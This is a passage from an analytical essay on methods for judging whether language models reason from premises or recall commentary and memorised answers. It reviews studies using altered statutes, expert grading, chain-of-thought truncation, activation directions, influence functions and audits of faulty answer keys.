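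GPT-3 did poorly on invented statutes in general. These errors aren't retrieval failures, since there was nothing to retrieve, and they are weak evidence about models three years newer. They show why the premises-only condition is necessary. If a model fails that condition, it cannot do the derivation, which is enough to explain its errors when the framework is named.

Blair-Stanek and colleagues also tested GPT-3 on real statutes, with and without the text in the prompt. On 100 true-or-false cases from SARA, it got 71% right when the prompt included the relevant section and 38% when the prompt only cited the section. With an instruction to think step by step, the figures were 65% and 49%. In one case, GPT-3 reasoned from a faulty memory of the law, "quoting" section 152(d)(2)(A) as a rule about brothers and sisters. That subparagraph covers children and their descendants, and siblings come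 in the next one.

More recent models recall the law much better. In *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026), a model wrote legal rules as computer functions. For US tax, the functions it wrote without any legal text were not clearly worse than those it wrote with the researchers' full set of sources. Supplying a famous statute no longer shows whether a model is using the text or its memory, so the evaluator has to change the statute.

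### Real statutes with changed numbers

Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026) made such a change in *Reasoners or Translators?* by altering amounts and dates in SARA's tax rules. They put the altered rules in the prompt and left the cases unchanged. They also made the same alterations to a version of the rules in Prolog, a logic programming language, and ran it to find the new correct answers. This is the published test closest to the changed-premise condition.

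Some of the questions ask whether a statement involving a calculation is true, and others ask for the exact tax owed. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for seven of the twelve models.

| Model | True or false, real rules | True or false, changed rules | Tax owed, real rules | Tax owed, changed rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99 | 84 | 81 | 75 |
| GPT-5 | 98 | 85 | 80 | 77 |
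| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98 | 85 | 70 | 66 |
| o4-mini | 97 | 85 | 59 | 65 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 95 | 84 | 49 | 30 |
| GPT-4.1 | 80 | 81 | 42 | 49 |
| GPT-4o | 80 | 81 | 10 | 20 |

Kordjamshidi and colleagues conclude that contamination had inflated the original scores and that models are unstable when the rules are new. The true-or-false results are weaker evidence for this than they seem. The nine models that scored at least 95% on the real rules all scored between 83% and 85% on the changed ones. Memory alone would hardly produce such a uniform result, because the researchers estimate that contamination was about 57% to 64% for o4-mini and over 90% for Gemini 3 Pro. More likely, the models got the same questions wrong, either because those questions were unusually hard or because the answer key was wrong.

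The study's other main comparison can't rule out a faulty key. When the models only translated each case into Prolog and a program applied the rules, accuracy on the true-or-false questions stayed high. But that program used the same altered Prolog rules that had produced the key. If those rules differed from the altered text, only a model that read the text would lose marks. The researchers checked the new rules by hand, but even an independent key can be wrong. On 52 US tax returns, *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* found that the model's functions followed the statute more closely than the independent key did.

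The questions about the amount owed are better evidence, because an exact tax bill is very hard to guess. A model that used remembered rates would fail every case that the change affected. Average accuracy across the twelve models fell only from about 58% to 56%, and three models improved. Most of the models that could calculate tax under the real rules could also derive it under rules that exist nowhere else. The clear exception was Claude Opus 4, which fell from 49% to 30%. Counting how many of its wrong answers match the tax due under the real law would show how many were retrieval failures.

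### When commentary misdescribes a practice

In law, the premises aren't always obvious. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which GPT decided legal cases by consistently following the relevant precedent, whether or not the defendant seemed sympathetic. Professional judges followed precedent less strictly, and GPT's decisions looked more like those of law students. Attempts to prompt GPT to decide like a judge failed.

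One explanation in *Silicon Formalism* is that GPT reproduces a secondary account of judging, because judges don't always give their real reasons in their opinions and textbooks present an ideal in which judges follow the law and never make it. That may be right, but students also followed precedent closely, and perhaps anyone would in an exercise where the decision affects no real person.

Whether GPT failed depends on the question. Its answers follow from the premises if the question is what the precedent requires, but not if it is what a real judge would decide. In the second case, the textbook ideal is a plausible source of the error. The prompt "decide this case" alone doesn't specify which question is meant.

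### The marks of a secondary account

Sometimes an evaluator has only a free-form answer and wants to know whether it came from the premises or from commentary. Four features can help, but some are much more reliable than others.

| Mark | Example | How far to trust it |
|---|---|---|
| Errors shared with commentators | The answer says that Hegel's method runs from thesis to antithesis to synthesis, as many textbooks do, though Hegel did not describe his own method that way | Strong, unless readers often make the same mistake on their own |
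| Stock examples in the usual order | An answer about Rawls moves from the veil of ignorance to the two principles and then to Robert Nozick's basketball player | Weak, because a model can derive a conclusion and then present it conventionally |
| Terms absent from the founding text | The answer calls Rawls a "luck egalitarian", a label that Elizabeth Anderson introduced in 1999 | Good evidence that the model has read commentary, which is certain anyway, but weak evidence that it recalled this conclusion |
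| Silence on cases that commentators never discuss | The answer assumes that the same group is worst-off in every arrangement | Weak until the evaluator asks about the missing case |

An evaluator has to check terms against the founding text. Rawls uses "maximin" in his book, for example, though this technical name for choosing the option with the best worst outcome sounds like commentators' jargon.

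When a model's answer leaves something out, a follow-up question makes the omission more informative. Textbook examples of the difference principle usually keep the same group worst off, so the question can use a case where that group changes. Between (10, 50, 60) and (60, 50, 11), the principle picks (60, 50, 11) because its lowest value is 11 rather than 10, even though the third group loses 49. A model that gets this right when asked can apply the principle to the case, whatever its first answer left out.

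Shared errors are the strongest sign that a model recalled commentary instead of reasoning from the premises. A model and a commentator can both derive a correct statement from the premises, so their agreement doesn't show that one copied the other. An error doesn't follow from the premises, and people who work independently should seldom make the same one. Scholars of ancient texts rely on this when they work out which manuscripts descend from which. If two copies share a string of peculiar mistakes, they probably have a common ancestor, while copies that share only correct readings may be unrelated.

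A model's agreement with commentators is stronger evidence of retrieval when the commentators are wrong, as some invented numbers show. Suppose commentators make a particular error, and a model that retrieves repeats it 80% of the time. A model that derives goes wrong 10% of the time and is equally likely to make any of five mistakes, so it makes this one 2% of the time. Seeing the error then favours retrieval by 40 to 1. If the commentators are right and both kinds of model agree with them 90% of the time, the agreement favours neither. The ratio for a shared error would also fall to 4 to 1 if the error were a natural one that 20% of careful derivations made.

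Original wording is weak evidence that a model derived its answer. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* reports that many of the more striking phrases models produced in philosophical conversations did not turn up in a Google search. That rules out copying those phrases from pages Google had indexed, but a model can still restate a commentator's argument in new words.

### Familiar readings of literary texts

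Few studies look directly at models repeating errors from commentary. The nearest large test is *The LALA Benchmark* (Foster, McGillivray and colleagues, 2026), which tested 17 models on 236 questions about language and literature. The questions came from linguists, philosophers and literary scholars, and some contain a false assumption or an altered text.

One question quotes Othello's speech to Desdemona that begins "Excellent wretch!" and asks how it demonstrates his jealous suspicions. Jealousy is the most famous theme of the play, but Othello has no suspicions at this point, and "wretch" was a term of tenderness. Another question quotes a passage of Kant with the word "genome" inserted. These are good items because the familiar reading conflicts with the words on the page. However, a model that explains Othello's "suspicions" may be deferring to the user. A neutral version, which asks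 what the speech reveals about Othello's feelings, would separate deference from recall.

Twenty of the questions had misleading assumptions or deliberately altered wording. Human markers gave the models an average of 25.4% on these, compared with 48.1% on questions about propositional logic. The averages include two models that lacked the later training in answering questions, and both models scored close to zero. The best models did much better across all subjects, with 72.3% for Claude Fable 5, 64.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 59.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

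Foster and colleagues say that models repeatedly offered a familiar interpretation without attending closely to the wording. Their scores can't show how many errors had this cause, because they measure how well an answer matches an expert's ideal answer. For example, all 17 models scored zero on a version of Hamlet's soliloquy rewritten in the style of a chatbot. GPT-5.6 Sol took the passage as a possible sign of suicidal intent and offered crisis advice, an error unrelated to commentary on *Hamlet*. Claude Fable 5's answer to the Kant question was blank.

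### Defining a concept and applying it

Textbooks are full of definitions, so a model can recite one without being able to use it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) measures how often this happens and names the problem after Potemkin villages, façades with nothing behind them. In its opening example, GPT-4o explains correctly that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme, then completes a poem with a word that doesn't rhyme. When asked whether the words rhyme, it answers correctly that they don't.

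One argument is that exams can test people's understanding because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. For example, somebody who can define a haiku can nearly always recognise one. If a model can misunderstand concepts in ways that no person would, passing the same exam is much weaker evidence that it understands them.

The test covered 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 concepts from game theory and 11 psychological biases. Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, had to define each concept, then classify examples, write new examples under constraints, and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit the concept. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time.

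The "potemkin rate" is the share of questions a model gets wrong about concepts it has defined correctly. It was 0.55 for classification and 0.40 for both writing and editing. Guessing would get half of the yes-or-no classification questions right, so the researchers doubled the error rate for that task to make 1 mean chance performance. The models actually got about 27.5% of the classification questions wrong.

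Failure rates also varied widely around the averages. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2-VL failed every time they were asked to construct examples in game theory, while no model failed more than 27% of the time when writing examples of psychological biases. Some of the game theory tasks required a three-by-three table of payoffs with no repeated numbers and an exact number of Pareto optimal outcomes, meaning outcomes where nobody can gain without somebody else losing. A model could understand the concept and still fail these tasks by losing track of the numbers.

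A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that the study has no human baseline. Students also memorise definitions that they can't apply, so the claim that people don't do this needs evidence. This is the most serious objection, because the study's whole argument rests on a contrast with people. The post also objects that doubling the error rates inflates them. That is fair for classification, but the post also halves the rates for writing and editing, which the researchers had not doubled, so the 40% figures for those tasks stand.

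The study supports a narrower conclusion than its title suggests. A correct definition is poor evidence that a model can apply the concept, so an evaluator shouldn't accept one as proof of derivation. But the failed applications aren't necessarily retrieval failures, since GPT-4o's bad rhyme, for example, isn't in any textbook.

All seven models are old by late-2026 standards, and there seems to be no published rerun on current ones. More recent studies of similar gaps give mixed results. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compares models' ability to say what a character knows with their ability to use this to predict or judge the character's behaviour. The size of the gap depended heavily on the task. On one test, a Llama model scored 99.4% on the character's state of mind and 27.5% on the applied questions. On another, the gap was never more than 8.5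 points, and on a third a Qwen model did better on the applied questions.

*Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) tested whether models act on the strategies they describe in markets where rival sellers choose their locations. GPT-4.1-mini described the correct strategy in roughly 30% of cases and almost never carried it out. Under one set of instructions, GPT-5-mini described and carried out correct strategies equally often, each in 25.9% of cases. The paper says this closes the gap, but its results also list a 14.8% gap for that condition. Apparently the model often described the right strategy in one case and carried it out in another. Comparing the described strategy with the model's actions case by case would reveal such mismatches, which equal averages can hide.

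### Grading by experts who do not know the source

People have to check answers that no program can. Boing Boing's *AI beat law professors in 75% of blind matchups, Stanford finds* describes a Stanford study in which 16 law professors answered 40 questions about contract law, then compared answers without knowing whether a colleague or a language model had written them. The professors preferred the model's answers in 75% of nearly 3,000 comparisons. They flagged 3.5% of the model's answers as potentially misleading or harmful, compared with 12% of the human answers.

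Hiding an answer's source from graders matters because they have expectations about AI, but it can't be done perfectly. According to a review, *From Text to Discovery* (2026), experts can tell AI-written philosophy from human work more often than chance, though less reliably than researchers had expected. In Foster and colleagues' study, the human markers could see the models' names, so their scores may partly reflect the models' reputations.

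But preference for an answer in a blind comparison doesn't show how the model produced it. Questions about contract law have well-known answers, so a model that recalled a good treatise would do well. University exams have the same limitation. TaxProf Blog's *Is AI's Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* (2026) notes that law professors had earlier graded OpenAI's o3 on the same curve as their students, with marks from B to A+.

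General impressions of an answer are also weak evidence of whether a model reasoned from the premises. In *Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?* (Meng, Ye and colleagues, 2025), 16 philosophy scholars and students rated anonymous answers by people and an AI system over three years. They thought the AI was good at formal logic and at reproducing knowledge, but weak in originality and dialectical reasoning. This fits the idea that models rely on commentary, but an answer's originality doesn't show whether it follows from the premises.

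Expert graders also learned their subject partly from commentary. A grader who has absorbed a standard misreading will mark it as correct, and the answer that best matches the literature may get the highest score. To avoid this, the evaluator should give graders the premises and ask them first whether the conclusion follows from those premises and which ones it uses, and then whether it matches a position they have seen in print. Together, the answers show whether there was a retrieval failure.

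Checking citations needs less judgement. For *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), a law graduate checked every law and precedent that the models cited. With worked examples in the prompt, 30.8% of o3's citations were false. Adding the text of the law reduced this to 22.8%, and for Claude 3 Opus the rate fell from 17.6% to 5.1%. Graders who haven't checked the citations may accept a conclusion that rests on an invented precedent, although inventing one isn't a retrieval failure.

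At least two experts should mark each answer. Their raw agreement overstates how consistent they are, because some of it would occur by chance. Suppose each accepts 70 of 100 answers and they agree on 80. If they had marked at random at those rates, they would have agreed on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the answers. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, gives the share of the possible improvement over chance that they achieved:

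κ = (0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

Markers agree much more readily on which model is better than on how to score a particular answer. When Foster and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol as an automatic marker, it agreed with the human markers on the better model in 132 of 136 pairs. Scores for the same model and question still differed by at least one point on a two-point scale in 20.7% of cases, partly because Sol was marking answers to reworded questions. A smaller automatic marker, Qwen3 14B, gave full credit to an answer that explained a joke by referring to a vinyl record, though there is no record in the question. A reliable ranking of models is therefore not enough to diagnose a retrieval failure, which depends on individual answers.

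Experts may disagree because one of them made a mistake, the model's answer was unclear, or the premises don't settle the question. The evaluator can check by having the experts derive their own answers before they see any others. If those answers differ, the problem lies in the question or the experts' derivations, not the model's answer.

For example, two experts on Rawls might disagree about whether the distribution (10, 50, 60) or (10, 50, 1000) is better. The smallest share is 10 in both, so the simple version of the difference principle doesn't rank one above the other. Rawls's book also gives a fuller version, which breaks ties by comparing the next-smallest share and so on upwards, and this ranks (10, 50, 1000) higher. An expert who thinks that an inequality must help the worst-off would prefer (10, 50, 60). Neither answer from a model can count as a retrieval failure unless the prompt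 specifies which version to apply.

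## What written reasoning and the model's internals can show

Most of the tests so far judge a model by its answers. Many models also write out their reasoning before answering, and this text may suggest that an answer was derived, though it doesn't settle the matter. For example, if the text weighs each door by how likely the host's move was and arrives at 1/2, the model seems to have derived 1/2.

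A model's written reasoning is weaker evidence of derivation than it appears. The model may have had the answer before it wrote the first step and added the steps only to justify it. It may also be reproducing a stored solution line by line, as with the popular but invalid argument about the three doors in the Monty Hall problem. Researchers have therefore tried removing the written steps, replacing them, and examining the numbers inside the model.

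### Cutting the reasoning short

The truncation test measures how much of its written reasoning a model needs. The evaluator lets the model reason in full, keeps only the first part of the text, marks the reasoning as finished and asks for the answer immediately. The evaluator repeats this, keeping 0% of the text, then 10%, 20% and so on, to see when correct answers start to appear.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, ran this test in 11 languages on 250 school mathematics problems and on much harder competition problems. They mainly tested three open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Before writing any reasoning, the models answered about 20% of the school problems correctly in English, French and Chinese.

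An early answer is less surprising if the visible text already states it. The researchers therefore calculated a score at each cut:

score = accuracy × (1 − share of solved problems whose answer is already in the visible text)

Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 problems from the first 30% of its reasoning, and the visible text already gives the answer to 15 of those 60. The score is 0.6 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.45, because the model solved 45 of the 100 problems before the answer appeared. The table shows averages over all the cuts.

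| Model and language | School problems: accuracy | School problems: score | Competition problems: accuracy | Competition problems: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-32B, English | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| R1-Qwen-32B, Swahili | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Nemotron-32B, English | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.43 | 0.02 |

The models seldom reached the answers to the competition problems before writing them down, so they needed the written reasoning to solve those problems. Much of the written reasoning on the school problems was unnecessary.

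Nemotron's low score on the school problems is misleading. The score drops as soon as the answer is written, so a model that writes it early scores lower. Nemotron often writes the correct answer within the first fifth of its steps and then continues at length. The later steps may check the answer, but the model cannot have used them to find it.

Only the cut at 0%, which removes all the written reasoning, shows that a model could answer before it wrote anything. With a cut at 30%, the model may have used the remaining steps and done the rest without writing it out.

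### Memory or silent arithmetic

A model that answers without visible reasoning may have remembered the answer or worked it out internally. The school problems come from a public collection, so the models may well have memorized the answers. Liu and colleagues took the problems that each model had solved without visible reasoning in at least one of ten attempts, and changed one number in each problem so that the old answer became wrong.

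Without reasoning, the models still gave the old answer to about 30% of the changed problems. In English, the 32-billion-parameter R1 model did so 32% of the time without reasoning and 20% of the time when it could reason first.

These figures overstate recall. About 10% of the changes did not alter the answer, and one chance match in ten attempts at a problem was enough to count. Both faults also inflate the 20% figure, so the extra 12 points without reasoning are a better guide to recall than the full 32%.

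The researchers conclude that the models partly memorised the problems but mostly recomputed the answers. Partial memorisation is well supported. However, the measure records only whether a model gave the old answer, so a model that gave some other wrong number would also seem to have recomputed. The share of correct new answers would have shown whether the models mostly recomputed.

The researchers also paraphrased the problems without changing the answers. The same model solved 81% of the English paraphrases without reasoning and 99% with it. As with other paraphrases, success is weak evidence about whether the model recalled the answer. The fall to 81% also doesn't show that the model depended on the original wording, because the researchers had selected problems it had already solved, and some of those successes would have been lucky.

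### Thinking longer in order to remember

If a model fails a question when it answers at once but succeeds when it thinks first, it may have derived the answer, or it may have used the thinking to search its memory.

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues from Google Research and the Technion tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they showed it the passage up to the missing name and asked it to continue, or to answer a question about the passage, without thinking. To test whether it could recall the fact, they asked four questions without the passage, two with the club as the answer and two with the band. The model had to answer each one correctly in more than half of its gradable attempts.

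GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without thinking they could not recall 26% to 34%. With thinking, stored facts that they still could not recall made up only 11% to 12% of all the facts. Across the models built for it, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that a model had stored but could not recall directly, and at most 20% of those that had failed the storage test.

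The definitions exaggerate the gap between storage and recall, because success on either of two tasks counted as storage, while recall required success on all four questions. They don't affect the comparison between recall with and without thinking, which used the same four questions. A model can't deduce where Oasis first played from other facts, so most of the improvement with thinking must come from better access to memory.

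Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6% with no reasoning to 26.2% with this filler on one set of factual questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the model was using the extra tokens to compute something, even though the words meant nothing. On the first set, the benefit shrank when the filler went beyond about 2,000 tokens.

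Real reasoning helped more than filler, partly because the model recalled related facts while reasoning. When asked to name the tenth king of Nepal at once, it wrongly said Jitari Malla. When it reasoned, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. The researchers then removed Birendra from the list and gave the model the rest with reasoning switched off, and it still named him. With filler of the same length, it named the seventh king instead.

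Recalling false facts while reasoning may make the final answer less accurate. On the first set of questions, the final answer was right in 41.4% of cases where all the checked facts in the reasoning were true, and in 26.4% of cases where at least one was false. Hard questions could produce both false facts and wrong answers, so Gekhman and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question, and they still found a difference. This second comparison is weaker evidence because it relies on the slope of a fitted line, and random variation in small groups of attempts would flatten that line even if false facts had no effect.

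Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found that four reasoning models did not by default reason as well as they could on factual questions, and that further training could improve their reasoning. They point out that text that helps a model recall a fact need not be a deduction, or even make sense to a human reader.

Improvement with longer thinking is therefore good evidence of derivation only if the model had no answer to recall. GPT-5's legal moves in randomly generated chess positions meet this condition, because the positions were almost certainly new. A model that changes its answer from 2/3 to 1/2 after thinking about the random host in the Monty Hall problem may instead have remembered the banana-peel variant.

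### Correct steps with wrong answers

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on a toy task, so they knew everything in the training data. The task has two operations on strings of letters. "Rotate" replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet, and "shift" moves the first letter to the end. Rotating APPLE gives NCCYR, and shifting that gives CCYRN. The models learned to write the intermediate string and then the answer.

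The researchers then asked for combinations of operations that were missing from the training data:

| Combinations in training | Combination tested | Intermediate step correct | Answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All except shift, shift | Shift, shift | 100% | 0.01% |
| All except rotate, rotate | Rotate, rotate | 100% | 0.01% |
| Rotate, shift | Shift, rotate | 0% | 100% |
| Shift, rotate | Rotate, shift | 0% | 100% |

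Rotating each letter of APPLE 13 places in the alphabet gives NCCYR, and doing it a second time should give APPLE. A model that has never seen two rotations combined writes NCCYR correctly, but then follows a familiar pattern and moves the first letter to the end, giving CCYRN. This is very close to a retrieval failure, because CCYRN is the right answer to a similar question in the training data.

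The last two rows show the opposite, a wrong intermediate step followed by a right answer. Shifting APPLE gives PPLEA, and rotating that gives CCYRN, the same result as doing the operations in the other order. A model trained only on "rotate, shift" therefore writes NCCYR instead of PPLEA as its intermediate step but still gets the right answer. An evaluator who marks only the steps or only the answer would misjudge half of these cases.

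Zhao and colleagues conclude that written reasoning can be a mirage produced by patterns in the training data. They also fine-tuned two open models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, on the toy data and found similar trends. But heavy training on a few patterns teaches a model to produce them, so the results don't show what the same model would do if someone explained the two operations and asked for a new combination.

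Variety in training also matters, as it did for the small models that Todd and colleagues trained on many different groups. In the toy task, adding examples of the missing combination, about 0.015% of the data, was enough for the model to learn it quickly.

The paper's theorem doesn't extend the result to large models either. It places an upper limit on a model's error, and the limit rises with the difference between the training and test questions. A high limit allows for errors but doesn't mean the model will make any. If no test question could have come up in training, the limit is higher than the worst possible error, so it rules nothing out. This was true of the clock-arithmetic model, which still got nearly all of its held-back sums right.

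So the experiment is poor evidence that current large models cannot derive answers, especially since models have worked out unfamiliar games and proved open conjectures. But it shows that a model's steps can be correct when its answer is wrong, and vice versa.

### A direction that separates two kinds of question

As a model processes a question, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. We can treat each list as a point in a space with one dimension per number. If the points for reasoning questions tend to fall in one region and those for recall questions in another, the line between the regions' centres gives a direction that separates the two kinds of question.

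Suppose each question's activations consist of only two numbers. Reasoning questions average (4, 3) and recall questions average (1, −1). The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). To score a question, we multiply its first activation by 0.6 and its second by 0.8, then add the results. The two averages score 4.8 and −0.2, and the midpoint between them is 2.3. A question at (5, 2) scores 3 + 1.6 = 4.6, which is on the reasoning side, while one at (2, 1) scores 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, which is just below the midpoint, on the recall side.

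Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, applied this method to four families of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The direction separated mathematics problems from factual questions in several subjects and in both English and Chinese. GPT-4o rated how much reasoning each question in a large exam required, and these ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with the questions' scores along the direction in one Llama model.

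The researchers then changed the activations while the models were answering. Shifting Gemma 2's activations towards the reasoning side raised its accuracy on the exam's reasoning questions from 29.2% to 44.7%, and shifting them towards the recall side raised its accuracy on the memory questions from 37.5% to 50.1%. Other gains were much smaller. Mistral improved by only 0.9 points on the reasoning questions, and it did not improve on one mathematics test.

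Hong and colleagues' most relevant experiment used a public set of school mathematics problems and versions of them with changed numbers. Pushing the models towards the recall side worsened their results more on the changed problems than on the originals. A slight push improved their results on the originals a little. We would expect this if the models had memorised some of the original answers, as Hong and colleagues suggest.

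However, they measured the direction at the last token of the question, before the model began its answer. The direction therefore detects the kind of question, but a model can answer a reasoning question from memory. The two versions of the Monty Hall problem are both reasoning questions, so both would probably score high even if the model then retrieved 2/3 for each.

### What the follow-up confirmed and disputed

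*Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, August 2026), a follow-up, examined the direction in a much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, using 200 mathematics problems and 200 factual questions of similar length. A single direction sorted 99.75% of them correctly into the two groups, matching a classifier that used all 1,024 activations.

But a classifier that used only the words in the questions sorted 96% of them correctly. Mathematics problems and trivia questions use different vocabulary, so the direction may partly reflect subject matter. Vocabulary is unlikely to fully explain the earlier finding that one direction works across languages and subjects, but Nabi is right not to treat the direction as a general axis of reasoning.

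The dispute is about whether the direction stays the same when a model is trained further. Nabi compared the model with a version that had gone through reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. A new direction fitted to this version still sorted 99.5% of the questions correctly, but its cosine with the old direction averaged only 0.45 across the layers, where 1 means the directions are identical and 0 means they are at right angles.

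That is a large rotation, but the two directions are still related, since two random directions in a 1,024-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.03 in absolute value. The old direction might still sort the questions fairly well, which could be tested by applying it to the new model. Until someone does that, an evaluator should measure the direction again for every version of a model.

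Nabi did not change any activations, so the follow-up does not test the claim that the direction controls how models answer. A better test of retrieval would use matched pairs such as the two Monty Hall games. If the activations could predict which models were about to give the remembered answer to the altered version, they would provide evidence about how the models answer as well as about the question.

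### Tracing answers to training documents

Unlike a search of the training text, influence functions estimate how much less likely a model would have been to produce a given text if a particular document had been missing from its training. Measuring this exactly would mean removing the document and retraining the model, which takes far too much computation to do for millions of documents.

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) estimated how much 5 million documents influenced two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They gave each model 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 reasoning questions, which involved simple arithmetic, the slope of a line through two points, or linear equations.

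For the smaller model, the 500 most influential documents included the answer to 55% of the factual questions, but to only two of the reasoning questions. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and none. Documents that influenced one slope question also tended to influence slope questions with different numbers. Factual questions mostly depended on separate sets of documents.

Many of the influential documents for the slope questions explained how to calculate a slope. Some gave the formula, (y₂ − y₁) ÷ (x₂ − x₁), and others implemented it in code. For each of the 20 slope questions, the larger model's 100 most influential documents included at least one of this kind. The model seems to have learned a method from documents about other numbers and applied it to the ones in the question, which is close to recalling a rule rather than a result.

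The missing answers are weaker evidence than the shared procedures. The 5 million documents were a sample of the training text, and when Ruis and colleagues searched part of it, they found a complete answer to just one of the 20 arithmetic questions. They found intermediate steps for 13 of the questions, in documents with little influence. They found hardly any for the slopes and equations. An answer that is absent from the sample can't appear among its most influential documents, whatever the model relied on.

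The researchers considered whether the models relied on rare documents outside the sample. They think this is unlikely for such simple arithmetic, and the shared influence of the procedures supports their view. They also tried control questions that looked like the reasoning questions but needed no reasoning, and mostly did not find the same pattern. Still, the study covers easy mathematics that the models could already do reliably, and it leaves out the later rounds of training. It shows that models can reason from learned procedures, but it doesn't rule out recall on famous problems.

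### Separating memory from reasoning in the weights

Merullo and colleagues' edit, which suppressed recitation but largely spared logical reasoning, relies on the curvature of the loss, or how sharply the loss rises when the weights change slightly in a given direction. A direction used only for one memorised passage has high curvature for that passage and almost none for other text, while a direction used for all text has moderate curvature throughout.

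Averaging curvature across passages reverses the order of the two directions. Suppose the first direction has a curvature of 500 for one passage and 0 for 999 others, while the second has a curvature of 5 for all 1,000. The averages are 0.5 and 5, so removing the directions with the lowest average curvature should remove recitation first.

Merullo and colleagues did this in three layers of OLMo 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters. It had recited 99.9% of a set of memorised passages exactly, and after the edit it recited 3.4%. They then compared its scores on other tasks with its scores before the edit:

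| Task | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |

Accuracy generally fell more on facts that appear less often in training text. It fell by 78% on the names of company chief executives but hardly changed on each country's largest city.

The mathematics result is harder to interpret. In one problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model wrote the same steps as the original and set up the same sum, 20 + 80 + 160, but answered 220 instead of 260. The addition may have depended on stored arithmetic facts, or on a precise calculation that uses weights needed for little else. The researchers leave both possibilities open, so an evaluator can't conclude that a model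 recalled an answer just because the edit made the model get it wrong.

The written reasoning in the sheep problem also leaves out how the model added the numbers. It shows only which numbers the model added, so reading it more carefully can't reveal the method.

### Who can use these methods

| Method | What the evaluator needs |
|---|---|
| Comparing answers with thinking on and off | Ordinary access to a model with this setting |
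| Truncating the reasoning or replacing it with filler | The full written reasoning and a way to change it before the model answers |
| Measuring or changing activations | The model's weights |
| Removing low-curvature directions | The weights and a large sample of text, plus the training text to identify memorised passages |
| Estimating the influence of documents | The weights, the training text and a great deal of computing power |

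For most of the strongest models, outsiders can use only the first method, while developers could use all of them. The studies of activations, weights and training documents described here used models with at most 35 billion parameters, and none shows how a leading model of late 2026 produces its answers.

The first method is more informative when the evaluator also alters the problem. If a model gives 2/3 for the random host with thinking off and 1/2 with thinking on, its quick answer was probably a retrieval failure, but its slower answer may be either a derivation or a better-targeted memory. A problem with an invented rule would help to distinguish these two possibilities.

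## Scoring the results and ruling out other explanations

A model can score low on a set of test questions for reasons unrelated to memory, so a low score alone is not evidence of retrieval. An evaluator has to rule out each rival explanation before counting a wrong answer as a retrieval failure.

| Rival explanation | Check |
|---|---|
| The answer key or the marking is wrong | An expert derives the answer again and compares it with the model's |
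| The question is ambiguous | Two experts answer it separately, using only the published wording |
| The model slipped while using a sound method | Read the working, and ask a shorter version of the question |
| The model ran out of tokens or refused to answer | Count unfinished answers separately from wrong ones |
| The model was unlucky | Repeat the question and ask several variants of it |

### Faulty keys and ambiguous questions

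*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) checked the grading of four physics benchmarks. The benchmarks' own graders had rejected 250 of GPT-5.6-Sol's 502 answers. Physics PhD students at Yale and elsewhere reviewed all 250. They found a fault in the question or its answer key in 143 cases, a correct answer that the grader had rejected in 95, and a real error by the model in only 12.

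Many of the grading errors came from programs that compare formulas. For the tension in a rope around three balls of weight P, the model answered P/(3√6) and the answer key had √6P/18. Multiplying the top and bottom of the first by √6 gives the second, but the program gave the answer no credit. Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs* describes a benchmark that rejected "5 dollars" because the answer key had "$5".

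One faulty answer key would have led an evaluator who trusted it to record a correct answer as a retrieval failure. The question asks whether a particle on a spring, slowed by friction, can ever return to its resting position sooner when the friction is below the level known as critical damping. The key gave the answer "No", which matches the familiar rule students learn, that critical damping gives the fastest return. The model answered yes, which follows from the premises, and the reviewer agreed. Critical damping is the fastest way to settle without overshooting, but a particle with less friction can reach the resting position sooner and then shoot past it.

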